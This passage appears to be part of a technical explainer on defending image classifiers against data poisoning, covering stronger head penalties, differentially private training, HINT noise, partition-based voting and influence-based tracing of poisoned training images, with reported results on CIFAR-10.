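The visible marks may be partly due to the scale of the representations. The collision search minimizes the distance to the target's representation while keeping pixel changes small, and β sets the balance between the two. If the new loss triples all distances between representations, the squared distance to the target becomes nine times as large. With the same β, the search then produces much larger pixel changes, even if φ is no harder to attack. Comparing both networks at the same limit on pixel changes would show whether φ has become harder to attack.

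The evidence has other weaknesses. The digit network's representation had only two entries, which makes the classes easy to plot but is weak evidence about networks with hundreds or thousands. The CIFAR-10 network hadn't finished training. Yaseen and colleagues report neither clean accuracy nor how often a complete attack gets its target misclassified, so we don't know how much accuracy the training loses or how much protection it gives.

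### More data and a stronger penalty on the head

On frozen features, a defender can also reduce how much any one image affects the head. When a target's score is written as a sum over the training photographs, photograph i has the weight αᵢ = uᵢyᵢ/(2λn), with λ setting the penalty on large weights. The doubt uᵢ can't exceed 1, so

|αᵢ| ≤ 1/(2λn)

Doubling either the number of photographs or the penalty halves this limit. With the penalty in the copy of Koh and Liang's code, 2λ is 0.001 and the limit is about 0.56. Raising the penalty tenfold lowers the limit to about 0.056.

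This doesn't make the head ten times as safe, because the penalty also shrinks the contributions of clean photographs. With a very strong penalty, the scores become so small that every doubt approaches one half, and the weight vector w points from the dog centroid to the fish centroid. All 900 dogs then count equally, so if an attacker moves one dog's representation by a full class radius, the dog centroid moves by only 1/900 of a class radius.

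The drawback is that the head no longer uses directions in which the classes differ slightly but reliably. This may not matter much for well-separated classes such as dogs and fish, but it could lower accuracy considerably for classes that overlap.

More data brings a similar benefit without this drawback, although the new data could also be poisoned. Consistent with this, an attack on a retrained head in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark became much less successful as the training set grew, even though the poisoned share stayed at 1%.

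Differentially private training limits each example's contribution in networks of any depth. It shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise to each update. The guarantee covers a change to one example and weakens as more examples change. Geiping and colleagues tested three noise levels against 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons. The two lower levels had no effect on the attack. At the highest, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 69.8%.

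### Noise guided by influence

*HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) takes the formula Koh and Liang used to change a training image's pixels and raise the loss on a target, and uses it instead to lower the average loss on 1,000 clean validation images. After a few passes through the data, HINT selects the half of the training images with the largest estimated influence on that loss and adds noise of up to 16 grey levels to them. It recomputes the noise twice during CIFAR-10 training. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of five and the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

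| Attack | Successes without HINT | Successes with HINT | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 5 | 0 | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| MetaPoison | 4 | 1 | 87.5% | 87.2% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 5 | 1 | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Feature collision | 5 | 1 | 89.4% | 92.2% |

On unpoisoned data, HINT lowered accuracy by 0.22 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.43 on handwritten digits. (Van and colleagues swap the two datasets in their text, so these figures follow their table.) Training took about 1.5 times as long. The accuracy loss and extra training time are small, but five trials are too few to distinguish one success from two or three.

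The influence estimates probably don't explain the protection. A good targeted poison hardly affects any image except its target, so it should have little influence on the average validation loss, and the selection may miss it. In a test with untargeted poison, adding noise to every image instead of the selected half lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The noise was at least as large as the attackers' changes, so it may simply have disrupted them. Van and colleagues downloaded the MetaPoison images ready-made, so at least that attack wasn't adapted to the noise.

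### Voting among models trained on separate data

To limit the effect of any one training example, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k parts, train a separate network on each, and have the networks vote. They assign each image to a part using only the image itself (the sum of its pixel values), so changing one image doesn't move the others to different parts. Adding or removing an example therefore changes at most one vote.

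Suppose 51 models vote on a photograph, 39 for "fish" and 12 for "dog". If an attacker flips 13 votes from fish to dog, fish still wins by 26 to 25, but a 14th flip makes dog win. The prediction can't change if the number of added and removed examples is at most half the gap between the two vote counts, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the gap is reduced by one before it is halved. Here the gap is 27, so the limit is 13 under either tie rule.

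Altering a photograph counts as removing the old version and adding a new one. The new version can have a different pixel sum and be assigned to a different part, so one alteration can change two votes. The 39-to-12 vote is therefore safe against any six altered photographs, which change at most 12 votes, but seven could change 14 and reverse the result.

This guarantee requires no assumption about representations. Altering a photograph changes at most two votes, however far its representation moves. The same limit holds if the attacker replaces the photograph with a different picture and a false label. The defender can compute the guarantee from data that may already contain poison. If the attacker made at most 13 additions and removals, the clean data would have given the same answer.

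*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each network is trained on only a fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The number of changes tolerated is the largest for which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and guaranteed to remain so. The last two columns are for a version that protects only against flipped labels.

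| Parts | Clean accuracy | Added or removed examples tolerated | Clean accuracy, labels only | Flipped labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

Nine added or removed examples correspond to only four altered images out of 50,000, while the attacks in the benchmark used 500. An attack beyond the limit could succeed, but won't necessarily. Using more parts doesn't help on this dataset, because the networks become too inaccurate to agree by a wide margin.

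The version for flipped labels loses much less accuracy because all the networks share one φ, trained without labels on all of the images. Sharing φ would be unsafe if the attacker could alter pixels, since poisoned images would affect every vote through it. But if φ comes from a trusted source, as Inception v3 did in Koh and Liang's experiment, the defender can keep it frozen and train only the heads on separate parts of the data, and the full guarantee holds. With 51 parts, each head would get about 35 of the 1,800 photographs, which may be enough for a task as easy as telling dogs from fish.

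*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no method can reliably tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Voting among separately trained models comes within a constant factor of this limit if the models use the most data-efficient learner. If the conjecture is right, better features protect a head mainly by letting it learn from fewer examples.

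### Tracing poison from a wrong answer

A defender who notices a suspicious prediction can look for the training images behind it, remove them and retrain. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects a prediction, do poorly at finding poisoned images. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain why in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. Networks often fit poisoned images so closely that the loss on them is almost zero, which makes their gradients, and so their estimated influence, tiny.

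In one experiment, researchers added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained on this mixture always classified new zeros as airplanes, whereas networks that had never seen the zeros did so about half of the time. The added zeros were clearly responsible, yet none of the four standard estimators of influence consistently ranked them among the five most influential images.

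Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction. The best version adds up the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training image and the suspicious prediction over snapshots saved during training:

influence ≈ Σ (ηₜ/b) · cos(gᵢ, g)

where ηₜ is the step size at snapshot t, b is the number of images in a batch, and gᵢ and g are the two gradients at that snapshot. A gradient-matching attacker maximises much the same quantity for the poisons' combined gradient.

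The defender then removes the images with unusually high influence, retrains, and repeats until the suspicious prediction changes. The attack on that target therefore always fails eventually, so the useful measures are how much clean data the method removes and how it affects other targets. Against the 2019 attack that surrounds the target, the method removed 65% of the poisons without changing accuracy. It removed 0.02% of the clean images, while Deep k-NN removed 4.3%. For a backdoor in speech recognition, cleaning up after one wrong answer cut the success rate on all the other targets from 100% to about 5%.

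The same scores can also help find the target, because a poisoned prediction depends on unusually many highly influential images. For the surrounding attack, the true target usually ranked first among the candidates. When attackers also optimised their poisons to have low scores, the target's ranking got only slightly worse.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to struggle if poisons are very few, make up about 10% of the data, or are no more influential than clean images. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding the target of an attack that alters one photograph, like Koh and Liang's. But if the defender already knows the target, the ranking only has to put the altered photograph near the top.

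In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also start from one wrong prediction, but they measure how each training image's influence score changes when they alter the test image. They blur, rotate or recolour the test image and pair it with a random label, which breaks its connection to the poisons. The poisons' influence then drops under almost every alteration, while the influence of clean images shows no clear trend. The method flags training images whose influence drops sharply nearly every time.

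The method was tested against three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After retraining without the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, while the next best methods achieved this in three. However, most of the flagged images were clean. For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, the method found 19.4% of the 500 poisons, and only 3.3% of the images it flagged were poisons. This implies that it flagged roughly 2,900 images, or 6% of the training set.

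Removing these images cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. When Li and colleagues removed the other 80.6% of the poisons, the success rate stayed at 100%, so about 97 poisons were enough. They conclude that those poisons account for nearly all of the attack's effect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first removal also took out about 2,800 clean images, some of which may have helped keep the target in the wrong class. Removing only the 97 poisons would test their explanation directly.

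Because so many clean images get flagged, how the defender removes the flagged images' influence matters. Continuing to train the network on the remaining images worked about as well as retraining from scratch and took less computation. Methods that raise the loss on the flagged images or delete the weights tied to them also removed the poison, but sharply reduced accuracy.

The starting example also affects the search. When Li and colleagues started from a known poison in the training set instead of the wrong prediction, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded every time. They add that two methods from 2025, by Coalson and colleagues and by Min and colleagues, typically need a larger set of identified examples. In one backdoor test, starting from ten wrong answers instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisons from 49% to 67%. A defender facing a backdoor can collect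 more wrong answers by adding the trigger to more images, but a targeted attack may produce only one.
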